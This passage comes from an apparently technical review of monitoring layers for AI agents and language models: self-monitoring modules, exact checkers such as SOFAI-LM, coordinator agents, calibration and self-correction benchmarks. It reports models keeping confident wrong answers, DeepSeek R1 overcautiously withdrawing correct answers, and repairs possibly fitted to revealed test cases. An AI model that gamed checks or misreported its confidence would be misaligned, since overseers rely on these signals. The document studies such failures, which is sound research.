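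In a two-dimensional version of the changing world, agents scored 0.041 with the modules and 0.057 without them. Xie reports only that the modules did not help, but they probably did harm. The published standard deviations are 0.015 and 0.019, so with twenty seeds each, the difference is about three standard errors. Its practical significance is doubtful because even the better agents died about 18 times for every item they ate and had barely learned the task.

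### Why the add-ons had no effect

The modules' outputs had become almost constant. In a run that Xie examined closely, confidence averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and it stayed flat when the agent died. The division of attention barely changed either.

Felt duration ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, which kept the discount factor between 0.99009 and 0.99027. Under the formula, even lowering the discount factor to 0.98 would require a felt duration of about 11, so this module had little chance of influencing anything.

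Xie also artificially changed the confidence signal by 0.5, roughly 250 times its usual variation, but the probabilities of the agent's actions stayed almost the same. The signal would therefore have had little effect on the agent's actions even if it had varied more.

According to Xie, the modules computed their outputs from the network's internal state, which already contained the same information in a more direct form, so the agent gained nothing in training by using those outputs to choose its actions. Any monitor with no information beyond what the base layer has shares this weakness.

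The experiment illustrates a general distinction between monitors in layered designs. A monitor is on the decision path if a change in its signal changes what the system does or how it learns. Otherwise, it is beside the path. The Auto GCAS monitor is on the path because its alarm makes the aircraft pull up, while a language model's reported confidence is often beside it.

A self-monitor can be accurate even when the agent's actions do not depend on it. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) trained agents in a small grid world to identify a faint cue and report their confidence, which came from a self-model that did not affect their actions. Across twenty seeds, the agents identified 88.5% of cues correctly with the self-model and 88.2% after Phua removed it. They gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 92% of the time with the self-model, but no more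 often than chance without it.

The unchanged accuracy follows from Phua's design, in which removing the self-model would not affect the agents' choices, so it isn't evidence about self-models in general. It does illustrate that an accurate monitor outside the decision path can't improve the agent's own choices. A person or a control layer could still use the monitor's signal to decide when to take over. Xie's add-ons couldn't be used even for this, because their confidence level never changed and so gave no warning.

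### Moving the signals onto the decision path

Xie then rewired the agent so that its behaviour depended on the modules. The exploration bonus used in training, previously fixed at 0.01, became 0.01 × (1.5 − c), where c is confidence. The shared workspace now ran when surprise exceeded a learned threshold, instead of on a schedule. The part of the network that chose actions received the self-model's forecast directly, along with a version of the current state that gave more weight to the groups that were predictable according to the self-model.

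After 50,000 steps in the changing world, the redesigned agent ate 1.08 items per death, compared with 0.90 for the agent with add-ons, and beat it on 13 of the 20 seeds. The effect size, d (the difference divided by the typical spread between runs), was 0.62, which is fairly large. The p-value was 0.06, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this big about 6% of the time.

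The redesigned agent compares much less favourably with the agent that had no self-monitoring, and this comparison is more important. The agent without self-monitoring scored 1.03, so the redesign's advantage was tiny (d = 0.15, p = 0.67). The wider network with no modules scored 1.18, higher than either, although its lead over the redesigned agent could also be due to chance. These results give no reason to choose a design with the modules.

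Xie suggests that the redesign mainly repaired damage done by the add-ons. Training the shared network to predict itself may have made it worse at choosing actions, which would explain why the agent with add-ons scored below the one with no modules. That difference was also not significant (p = 0.14), so this explanation is tentative.

Tests of each connection on its own suggest that the benefit comes from the self-model. The agent scored 1.04 with only the self-model's forecast and weighting connected, compared with 0.96 for confidence alone and 0.94 for surprise alone. But the self-model connection also doubled the number of inputs to the part of the network that chose actions, adding about 1,000 parameters, so the extra capacity could explain the benefit. Xie proposes feeding random numbers into the same inputs as a control, which would separate the two explanations.

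The confidence connection may also have had little effect despite being on the path. If confidence had stayed near 0.47, as it did in the add-on design, the exploration bonus would have been 0.0103 instead of 0.01. Xie doesn't report whether confidence varied more after the redesign.

### A written response and a learned one

The metacognitive loop helped where Xie's modules did not, partly because it was part of the agent's decision process from the start. A programmer had written the rule that connected the alarm to the reset, and the Q-learner could not bypass it. Xie's modules relied on the agent learning to use their signals during training.

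The change was also easier for the loop to detect, because its rewards stayed fixed for 10,000 moves and then changed once. An unexpected reward was therefore strong evidence that the policy was out of date. In Xie's changing world, the agent met poisonous food, noise and predators that changed speed throughout its life, and most surprises gave it no reason to change its policy.

More importantly, the loop's response suited the problem. The Q-learner was failing because its table was outdated, and erasing the table fixed that. An agent that is unsure whether food is poisonous benefits much less from detecting its uncertainty if safe and poisonous items look identical, because exploring more won't teach it to tell them apart.

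Since the experiments differ in all these ways, they can't show which difference matters most. A new experiment could separate them by adding an abrupt change to Xie's world, for example by making two visibly different foods swap their effects halfway through training. It would compare an agent with no monitor, one with a written rule for responding to surprises, and one that had to learn its response. A fourth agent would apply the same written response equally often but at random times. If this agent did as well as the one with the written rule, the monitor's alarms would add nothing.

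### What twenty seeds can establish

Learning agents vary so much from run to run that comparisons based on a few runs are unreliable. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, found a significant difference (p = 0.031) between two sets of five runs of the same algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports a similar result from ten runs of one algorithm split into two groups. Xie's twenty seeds are a clear improvement on the five or fewer that were common then.

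They are still too few for the effects in question. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a standard calculation for the number of seeds that each version needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly

n = 16/d².

Twenty seeds can therefore reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Colas and colleagues similarly calculate that a difference of 0.9 requires 17 seeds. Detecting an effect of 0.62, the redesign's advantage over the add-ons, would take about 40 seeds per version, and detecting an effect of 0.15 would take about 700. Pairing runs by seed, as Xie did, can reduce the number of seeds needed if the same seed makes both agents do well or badly.

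The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that self-monitoring is useless. A rough 95% interval for the effect of self-monitoring, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from 0.16 items per death worse to 0.26 better. At the upper end, the modules would improve the score by a quarter.

The positive result needs the same caution. Xie compares the redesigned agent to the one with add-ons three times, and the p-value of 0.06 comes from the most favourable comparison. After 10,000 steps in the changing world, the redesigned agent scored slightly lower than the agent with add-ons, 0.84 to 0.87. With the standard correction for three comparisons, a result would need a p-value below 0.017 to be significant.

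The finding that the network did not use its add-ons is better supported, because Xie tested it directly by changing a signal and observing the actions. It may not hold for other agents, since these had fewer than 40,000 parameters and acted in very simple environments. A larger network in an environment with more hidden information might learn to use the same signals. However, agents this small take little compute to train, so training each version with several hundred random seeds may well be practical.

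## SOFAI-LM, a language model supervised by an exact checker

Xie's modules gave the network no new information. A monitor can do far better on tasks where a short program can determine whether an answer is correct. SOFAI-LM, a 2025 design from IBM and the University of South Carolina, uses such a program to supervise a language model.

SOFAI-LM is based on SOFAI ("slow and fast AI"), which dates from 2021 and, like the design by Sethi and colleagues, switches between a fast and a slow mode. A fast solver, usually trained on data, proposes an answer. A slow solver, usually a search program that follows explicit rules, is more reliable. A metacognitive module accepts the fast solver's answer if that solver's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise calls the slow solver. The fast solver gets one attempt and no feedback on its mistakes.

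Khandelwal, Pallagani and colleagues (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring*, let the module test each answer, describe the errors and ask again. Their fast solver was a language model, Mistral 7B, and their slow one was DSATUR, a classical search algorithm. They report a success rate 10.5% higher than DSATUR's own, in up to 30% less time. (Every solver had 200 seconds per problem, so a slow success counted as a failure.)

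Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, built SOFAI-LM by keeping the loop but replacing the search algorithm with a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The ordinary language model is the base layer, the checker is the monitoring layer, and the control layer is the rule for retrying or handing over to the reasoning model as a fallback. The normative layer is the rule of the puzzle or, for code, a set of tests.

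### Colouring a graph

A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). The task is to give each vertex one of k colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Exam timetabling has this structure, with exams as vertices, time slots as colours, and an edge between any two exams that share a student. Checking a colouring takes a single pass through the edges.

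The module scores a colouring y by the share of edges that obey the rule:

C(y) = (edges whose two ends have different colours) / (all edges).

The algorithm then works as follows.

1. The language model proposes a colouring.
2. The module computes C(y) and returns the colouring if the score is 1.
3. Otherwise, it lists the neighbours that share a colour and adds a small solved example taken from the part of the graph where they occur.
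4. The language model tries again with this feedback, up to a limit of T attempts.
5. If all T attempts fail, or the score stops improving, the module calls the reasoning model and returns its answer.

Take a graph with vertices A to E, edges AB, AC, BC, CD and DE, and three colours. A run might look like this.

| Attempt | A | B | C | D | E | Broken edges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
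| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | BC, DE | 3/5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | AC, CD | 3/5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | none | 1 |

The second attempt fixed both edges named in the feedback but broke two others, because C has three neighbours. A module that called the reasoning model as soon as the score failed to rise would have done so one attempt too early. The 2024 system waited for five attempts without improvement.

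Feedback needs to be complete to be useful. In a ten-vertex example from Khandelwal and colleagues, the first colouring gives both ends of four of the 12 edges the same colour, but the printed feedback lists only three of these conflicts. The algorithm collects every conflict, so the omission is probably an error in the illustration, not the software.

For colourings, the checker has a catch rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of zero. The formula from the thousand-task example then gives E(1 − r) remaining errors, where r is the share of errors that the retries and the fallback repair. The layer can't spoil a correct colouring, so it can do no harm beyond wasting time.

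The checker can't verify an answer of "not solvable", because there is no colouring to score. That is the right answer for this graph with two colours, since A, B and C are all joined to one another. DSATUR can prove that no valid colouring exists by exhausting the possibilities, but a reasoning model can only give that answer without proof. Replacing DSATUR with a reasoning model therefore removed that guarantee. The published workflow also ends with the reasoning model's answer, with no mention of checking it, although checking a colouring takes very little computation.

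### Results on graphs and faulty programs

The main experiments used Granite 3.3 8B, with its reasoning mode switched off, as the fast solver and DeepSeek R1 8B as the slow one. Khandelwal and colleagues generated 100 random graphs of each size, from 5 to 25 vertices, some of them impossible to colour. They also used the Python and C++ parts of DebugBench, a collection of programs with deliberately inserted bugs. The module sent each repaired program to LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, which ran it on hidden tests. If the repair failed, LeetCode returned the share of tests passed and the last failing test, including its expected output.

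| Problems solved | Reasoning model alone | SOFAI-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs with 25 vertices | 2% | 42% |
| DebugBench, Python | 37% | 70% |
| DebugBench, C++ | 40% | 73% |

The researchers also ran the retry loop without the reasoning model, with limits of 5, 10 and 15 attempts. The success rate rose with each increase in the limit, but the largest gain came from the first five attempts. The loop alone solved more problems than the reasoning model, and on graph problems its lead grew as the graphs got larger. The results were in the same direction when Llama 3.1 was the fast solver, and when Qwen 3 8B or Granite's own reasoning mode was the slow solver.

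The fallback can have contributed very little on large graphs. The fallback model solves 2% of 25-vertex graphs by itself, so it is unlikely to solve many of those still unsolved after 15 attempts. Nearly all of the gain on these graphs must come from checking and retrying, which leaves little of SOFAI's original division of labour between a quick solver and a dependable one.

Feedback that itemised the errors worked better than the same information in one line, and a memory of solved problems worked better than a full record of past attempts. The best combination produced the 42% in the table, at an average of 27 seconds per graph. Oddly, the researchers cite this comparison as their reason for using one-line feedback in debugging.

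They also tested what to pass to the reasoning model after the fast model failed: the problem alone, the problem with the best attempt, or the problem with every attempt and all the feedback. (In debugging, the "best" attempt was the last one.) On graph problems, passing the problem alone gave the highest success rate with every pair of models, and the extra material made the reasoning model slower and less accurate. In debugging, the ranking was reversed, and the full history generally worked best.

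Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that this depends on how much of a failed answer is worth keeping. A faulty program in DebugBench is correct except in one place, so a record of failed repairs helps narrow the search. A bad colouring may need changes everywhere, so the reasoning model may do better without seeing it. This explanation is a conjecture, but designers could test both kinds of handover on their own task without knowing the cause.

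### Which system is faster

According to the paper's abstract, SOFAI-LM has significantly lower inference time than a reasoning model. The results section describes the reasoning model as "faster on average", but the next sentence concludes that the retry loop uses much less time.

The supplement shows that whether SOFAI-LM is faster depends on the task and the models. In debugging, it was faster with all four pairs of models, though only slightly with Llama 3.1. With DeepSeek, it was faster on graphs of 20 and 25 vertices. When Granite filled both roles, its reasoning mode was faster on graphs of up to 15 vertices, and the retry loop was faster on larger ones. Qwen was faster than the retry loop at every graph size. The abstract's claim is therefore too broad, but it seems to hold for debugging and for most of the large graphs.

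Time per attempted problem is a poor measure when one system nearly always fails. SOFAI-LM takes 27 seconds per graph and solves 42% of them, which works out to about 64 seconds per solved graph. The reasoning model solves only 2%, so it would have to finish each attempt in 1.3 seconds to match that.

### What the reasoning model was given

The success rates are harder to interpret than the times because SOFAI-LM had up to 15 attempts with exact feedback, and then the reasoning model's attempt as well. The reasoning model on its own apparently had one attempt at each problem, since Khandelwal and colleagues describe no feedback or retries for it.

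An exact checker makes repeated attempts valuable even without feedback, because the system can keep any answer that passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For the reasoning model on 25-vertex graphs, p is 0.02, and 15 attempts would give 26%. On the Python programs p is 0.37, and three attempts would give 75%, more than SOFAI-LM's 70%. On the C++ programs, three attempts would give 78%.

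These figures are upper limits because some problems are much harder than others, and a model that fails a hard one will probably fail it again. The experiments also made each model always choose the most likely next token, so repeating a prompt would have produced the same answer. A test of retries would need some randomness in that choice. Three calls to a reasoning model take three times as long as one, so SOFAI-LM might still be faster, but retries alone could explain much of the difference in accuracy.

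The fairest comparison in the paper uses Granite in both roles. In debugging, the loop using Granite's fast mode, with its reasoning mode as backup, solved more than twice as many problems as the reasoning mode alone, in less time. Both sides used the same model, so the gain came from checking, feedback and retries, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Two further baselines would separate them. In the first, the module's feedback to the fast model would be only that its answer was wrong. If SOFAI-LM beat this baseline, the detail in its feedback would be useful. In the second, the reasoning model would go through the same loop, with the same feedback and total computing time. If SOFAI-LM beat that one, a fast model would be the better one to supervise.

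Another problem with debugging is that the same tests supplied the feedback and determined the score. In one example, a program had to find the kth factor of n, and the feedback revealed that it had returned −1 for n = 4 and k = 3, when the answer was 4. This feedback is realistic, since programmers do work with failing tests, but hidden tests are meant to show whether a repair works on cases its author hasn't seen. After 15 rounds, a repair could pass partly because the model had fitted it to the revealed cases. The researchers could have used half of the tests for feedback and the rest for scoring.

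The experiments support using an exact checker where one exists and retrying when an answer fails, but they don't show that a small supervised model reasons better than a reasoning model with access to the same checker.

### A coordinator in place of a checker

Many tasks, such as judging a merger, have no exact checker. One substitute is to have a model correct itself without outside feedback. Another is to put a second model in charge of the first. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a large comparison of such arrangements.

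Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were current in 2025. In an independent team, three agents worked separately and a final step combined their results. In a centralised team, a coordinator divided the work among three agents, reviewed their output and could send them back to work for up to five rounds. Other teams debated among themselves, with or without a coordinator. Prompts and tools were the same throughout.

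| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with independent team | Change with coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

The changes are relative. In financial analysis, for example, the coordinator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. It did better than the independent team on five of the six tasks, but clearly better than a single agent on only one. The two bottom rows are less certain than the others because each is based on 20 problems per model.

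Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In Minecraft, each crafting step uses up materials that later steps need, so an agent working on part of the plan soon has outdated information about the inventory. The team then uses some of its limited budget on messages, which leaves less for planning.

### The figures 17.2 and 4.4

The study's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. The first version of the paper defined amplification as the team's probability of failure divided by a single agent's. The figures can't fit that definition, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the time on the first four tasks. Even a team that always failed would have a factor of only 1.87.

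A later version describes them as trace-level measures, which come from the agents' transcripts and not from their final results. The final results give much smaller ratios. On the same four tasks, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, 1.18 times the single agent's rate, and centralised teams failed 53.7% of the time, 1.01 times the single agent's rate. Kim and colleagues also found that trace-level amplification had no significant overall effect on success after they allowed for the other features of a team.

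Other researchers have nevertheless reused the figures as if they measured failures. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes both figures alongside a theorem that rules out that reading. The theorem covers n agents working on separate subtasks, each with an independent probability p of error, where one uncorrected error spoils the result. The team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. Under these assumptions, Kim and colleagues' independent teams, which had three agents, could fail at most three times as often as a single agent.

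If p is 10%, a team of three unchecked agents fails 27.1% of the time. By the same reasoning, if a coordinator catches and repairs 75% of the errors, the error rate per subtask falls to 2.5% and the team fails 7.3% of the time. A single unchecked agent that did all three subtasks would also fail 27.1% of the time, so the "amplification" comes from the number of subtasks as much as from the number of agents. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which an exact checker avoids but a coordinator may not.

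### What the coordinator costs

A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task and a centralised team took 27.7. The centralised team completed less than a third as many tasks per thousand tokens. Kim and colleagues say that they matched the teams for reasoning tokens, so the messages between agents presumably used additional tokens. Across the first four tasks, the extra turns and tokens did not improve the success rate, which was 46.3% for centralised teams and 46.6% for single agents.

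Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination brings little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, and they call this their most robust finding. The idea is plausible, since a better base layer leaves fewer errors to catch, but the statistical evidence is weaker than they claim. The p-value they cite, 0.004, is for a term showing that teams do well on the tasks where single agents do well. The term for diminishing returns has a p-value of 0.105 once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark.

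Some newer models also gained more from a coordinator. On web research, a coordinator raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's success rate from 34% to 48% and Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 44%, but GPT-5.2's only from 45% to 48%.

The coordinator's quality seems to matter less than that of the agents it supervises. Kim and colleagues tested teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company on web research. For all three companies, a weak coordinator with strong agents beat a strong coordinator with weak agents. With Anthropic's models, the success rates were 42% and 37%.

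None of these comparisons isolates monitoring, because the coordinator also divides the work and combines the results. The gain in financial analysis may come mostly from dividing the work, since independent teams with no reviewer improved on the single agent by 57%. However, Kim and colleagues report that teams with some form of cross-checking reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where the outputs are structured numbers and easier to verify.

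A cleaner experiment would change only whether the coordinator reviews the work. The first team's coordinator would assign and combine the work, and the second team's would also check it. For software repair, a third team could receive test results instead of the coordinator's opinion, with separate tests used for the final score. The difference between the second and third teams would measure how much reliability is lost when a model's judgement replaces an exact checker.

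## Language models that check their own answers

When no exact checker exists, a system can still have a language model review its own answer, so the model serves as both the base layer and the monitoring layer. This takes few resources and works on any kind of question, but the review can draw only on what the model has learned and its input.

Useful self-checking requires three abilities: recognising that an answer is probably wrong, acting on it, and producing a better answer. It is possible to have one without the others. A student in an exam may suspect a mistake and hand the paper in anyway, or cross out a correct answer and write a wrong one.

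### Calibration and AUROC

Researchers measure a model's confidence either by asking the model for a number or by reading the probability it assigned to its answer. They then test whether the confidence is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be correct.

Researchers also test whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

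Suppose a model answers five questions. It assigns confidences of 90%, 80% and 60% to its three right answers, and 70% and 50% to its two wrong ones. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The average confidence is 70% but only 60% of the answers are right, so the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

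A model that got three of the five right and reported 60% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its confidence would be no use for deciding which answers to check. Calibration is also easier to fix than AUROC. Subtracting 10 points from every figure in the example corrects the average but doesn't change the order, so the AUROC stays the same.

With more data, researchers group answers by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. If a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, the gap is 10 points. If it gives another 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right, the gap is 0. The expected calibration error is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

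How informative a model's confidence ratings are depends partly on the scale researchers use. According to Liu and colleagues, a study by Dai found that when models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, three values accounted for over 75% of the responses. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings.

### Twenty models asked to keep or withdraw

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, from April 2026, measures what models do with their answers instead of asking them for a number. It tested 20 models from six companies on 524 questions. The six tasks cover learning categories of invented words, judging factual claims, working out what a speaker means, reading ambiguous passages, comparing quantities such as 0.000999 and 0.00100, and deciding when to ask for help.

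In the first five tasks, the model answers and then chooses whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. The main score is

withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn,

which is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. A model that keeps everything scores zero, and so does one that withdraws everything.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, at 39.4 points, and GPT-5.4 scored 27.9. Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than nine in ten of its answers in four tasks where it had answered every question correctly, so a system that acted on those withdrawals would have discarded over 300 correct answers.

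Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model monitors itself. Across the 20 models in the battery, the correlation between the two was only 0.16, and with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.56. The abstract describes the two rankings as "largely inverted", which would mean that more accurate models monitor themselves worse, but the battery doesn't show such a trade-off.

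The scores of accurate models also depend on very few errors. Sonnet's best result was 93 points on comparing quantities, where it answered 86 of 88 questions correctly. That score is consistent with Sonnet withdrawing both wrong answers and six right ones. In the task with invented words, Sonnet made 13 errors and scored only 8.3 points, but the average gives the two tasks equal weight. Each model also received each question only once.

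In the sixth task, the model chose whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. A direct answer earned full credit if it was right, an answer with a hint earned half, and declining earned a quarter. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which the paper describes as monitoring without regulation. But under these rules a direct answer is the best choice whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the paper describes as capable of both monitoring and regulation, asked for a hint on 13.9% of questions and scored 0.80, compared with Sonnet's 0.91, so Sonnet may have had little reason to ask.

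The most worrying result comes from six trick questions about invented words. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, and they kept and bet on every one of those answers.

### From confidence to action

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a model's confidence influences its decision to abstain. They put 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, first with four options and then with a fifth for abstaining. The model's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on in the second, and the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty.

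At first GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. When it could abstain, it abstained on 56.6%, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only to 69.1%. If the answers it still gave were unchanged, abstaining removed a fair share of the wrong answers (about 63%) but also far too many of the right ones (about 53%).

This is odd because Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's confidence. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, the most confident 43.4% of answers would be right about 94% of the time. Either the reported AUROC is too high or GPT-4o used its confidence very inefficiently. The instructions may also have contributed, since they included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

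To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They computed the average difference in activity between its high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed new questions. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7.0% at the high-confidence one. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. Gemma's decisions about whether to answer clearly depended on the confidence signal, but the signal contained little information about whether its answers were right (AUROC 0.62).

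One weakness is that the researchers chose the examples by comparing confidence in the best answer with confidence in the option to abstain. The pattern may therefore partly represent a readiness to answer, which would itself change the abstention rate. The researchers also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the finding covers four models that do abstain and provides little evidence about models that rarely do.

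*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of 16 models, found less encouraging results. It first measured each model's accuracy in eight subject areas and labelled the areas below that model's median as weak. The models then did two-part tasks, with each part drawing on a different area. They could proceed alone, use a tool or pass the work on. The confident failure rate is the share of parts from weak areas that the model attempted alone and got wrong.

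| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about weak areas | 60.0% |
| Model sees its own scores | 60.5% |
| Model sees its scores and an instruction to use them | 51.4% |
| A separate program uses the scores to route the work | 14.3% |

Giving the models accurate information about their weaknesses had no effect by itself. Upreti and colleagues connect this to Nelson and Narens's case of monitoring without control.

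The fall to 14.3% overstates the improvement, because work that the program sends to a fallback can't count as a confident failure, even if the fallback also gets it wrong. The success rate of the whole system is more informative, and it rose from 37.3% to 47.5% with a fallback that was right 50.2% of the time. The models would have succeeded on 38.7% of the work that the program sent away, so routing helps only if the fallback is right more often than that.

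Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found nearly the reverse. When models decided whether to take on tasks where failure was costly, their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but every model's estimates were too high. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks.

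These findings are compatible because a model can act sensibly on its own estimate, as Barkan and colleagues found, and still make no use of a table of scores added to its prompt. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested models on games in which they could answer or delegate. He found that recent models could detect and act on an internal signal of confidence, but the ability was limited and depended on the context.

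It probably makes sense for designers to take the decision away from the model. A program can compare the model's confidence with a fixed threshold, as in the control layer around Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned earlier, and designers can adjust the threshold to how serious errors would be. GPT-4o was hard to tune by instruction. When told to abstain if its confidence was below 46%, it still abstained half the time when its confidence was 80%.

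### Self-correction since 2023

Abstaining avoids an error but leaves the question unanswered. In 2023, methods such as Self-Refine seemed to show that a model could repair its answer by criticising it. Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang and colleagues, reported that models often failed to improve their reasoning when they reviewed it without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse.

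Some of the earlier gains had depended on access to the correct answers. If a system retries only when its answer is known to be wrong, it can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. Without that knowledge, the model has to find its own mistakes, which is often harder than correcting them. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) cites work by Tyen and colleagues showing that a model may be able to correct an error that someone points out even when it can't find the error itself.

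Zhang asked 29 open models to revise their answers, and separated the answers that revision repaired from those it spoiled. If A is the share of answers that were right at first, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate,

where the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers repaired and the harm rate is the share of right answers spoiled. This is the formula from the thousand-task example, with the model as its own fallback. Two of Zhang's results show how much depends on A.

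| | Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | Llama 3.1 70B, yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model corrected the same share of its errors and made a much smaller share of its right answers wrong, but revision still lowered its score because it started with many more right answers. At 89.3% accuracy, with 35% of errors corrected, revision raises the score only if less than about 4.2% of right answers become wrong.

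Some of the smaller model's gain may come from repairing answers that were cut short or badly formatted the first time. Its starting score of 17.4% is suspiciously low for Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics.

Across all the models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 in mathematics and 9 of 26 on a test of inferring causes from correlations. Zhang gave 11 models five differently worded instructions to revise the same answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it the least, while forceful encouragement to switch answers added more bad changes than good ones.

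One remedy is to revise only when the first answer looks doubtful. Zhang trained small selector programs to make that choice from features such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5 7B on the reading questions, always revising cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3 Coder on the causal questions, however, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision produced none of that gain. These results are exploratory because Zhang could not confirm for every model that the selector's training and test questions were separate.

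Since 2023, training has changed in two ways how models check their own answers. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to teach models to verify and correct their responses, and Zhang cites 2025 work on this by Kumar, Ma and their colleagues. Reasoning models also do much of the checking before they give a first answer, by criticising and revising their work.

A separate review may then have less to fix. In Zhang's mathematics test, Phi-4-reasoning-plus first answered 92.5% of the problems correctly. Revision corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 correct ones wrong. On the causal questions, where the model had more errors to fix, revision raised its accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. But Zhang had limited the length of the model's reasoning, and about half of its first attempts at the mathematics problems reached the limit. If the same happened on the causal questions, part of the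 gain may come from the extra reasoning that revision allowed.

Models that reason better aren't clearly better at judging their own performance. Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting their own success on long tasks, and were sometimes worse. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Sha and others in which long chains of reasoning improved performance but made it harder for models to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. That study used only puzzles about manipulating digits.

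### Ignorance and second looks

In principle, self-review must fail in some cases. Suppose a model has learned that a treaty dates from 1848, when the correct year is 1846. When it reviews its answer, it finds the same wrong year in its memory. Thinking longer can give it more reasons to believe 1848, but can't give it the correct year. The models' errors on the trick questions in the monitoring battery seem to be of this kind, since whatever led them to the wrong answers also led them to bet on those answers.

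The reply is that recognising an error can be easier than avoiding it, as Davidson and colleagues found for newly learned facts. The clearest examples are problems with explicit constraints. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, the task is to make every bracket of a logical formula true, for example

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C).

Setting A and C to true and B to false works. As with timetables, checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

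Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models review their answers to SAT problems and to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning.

| Share correct, before and after review | SAT | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
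| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on the exam) | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

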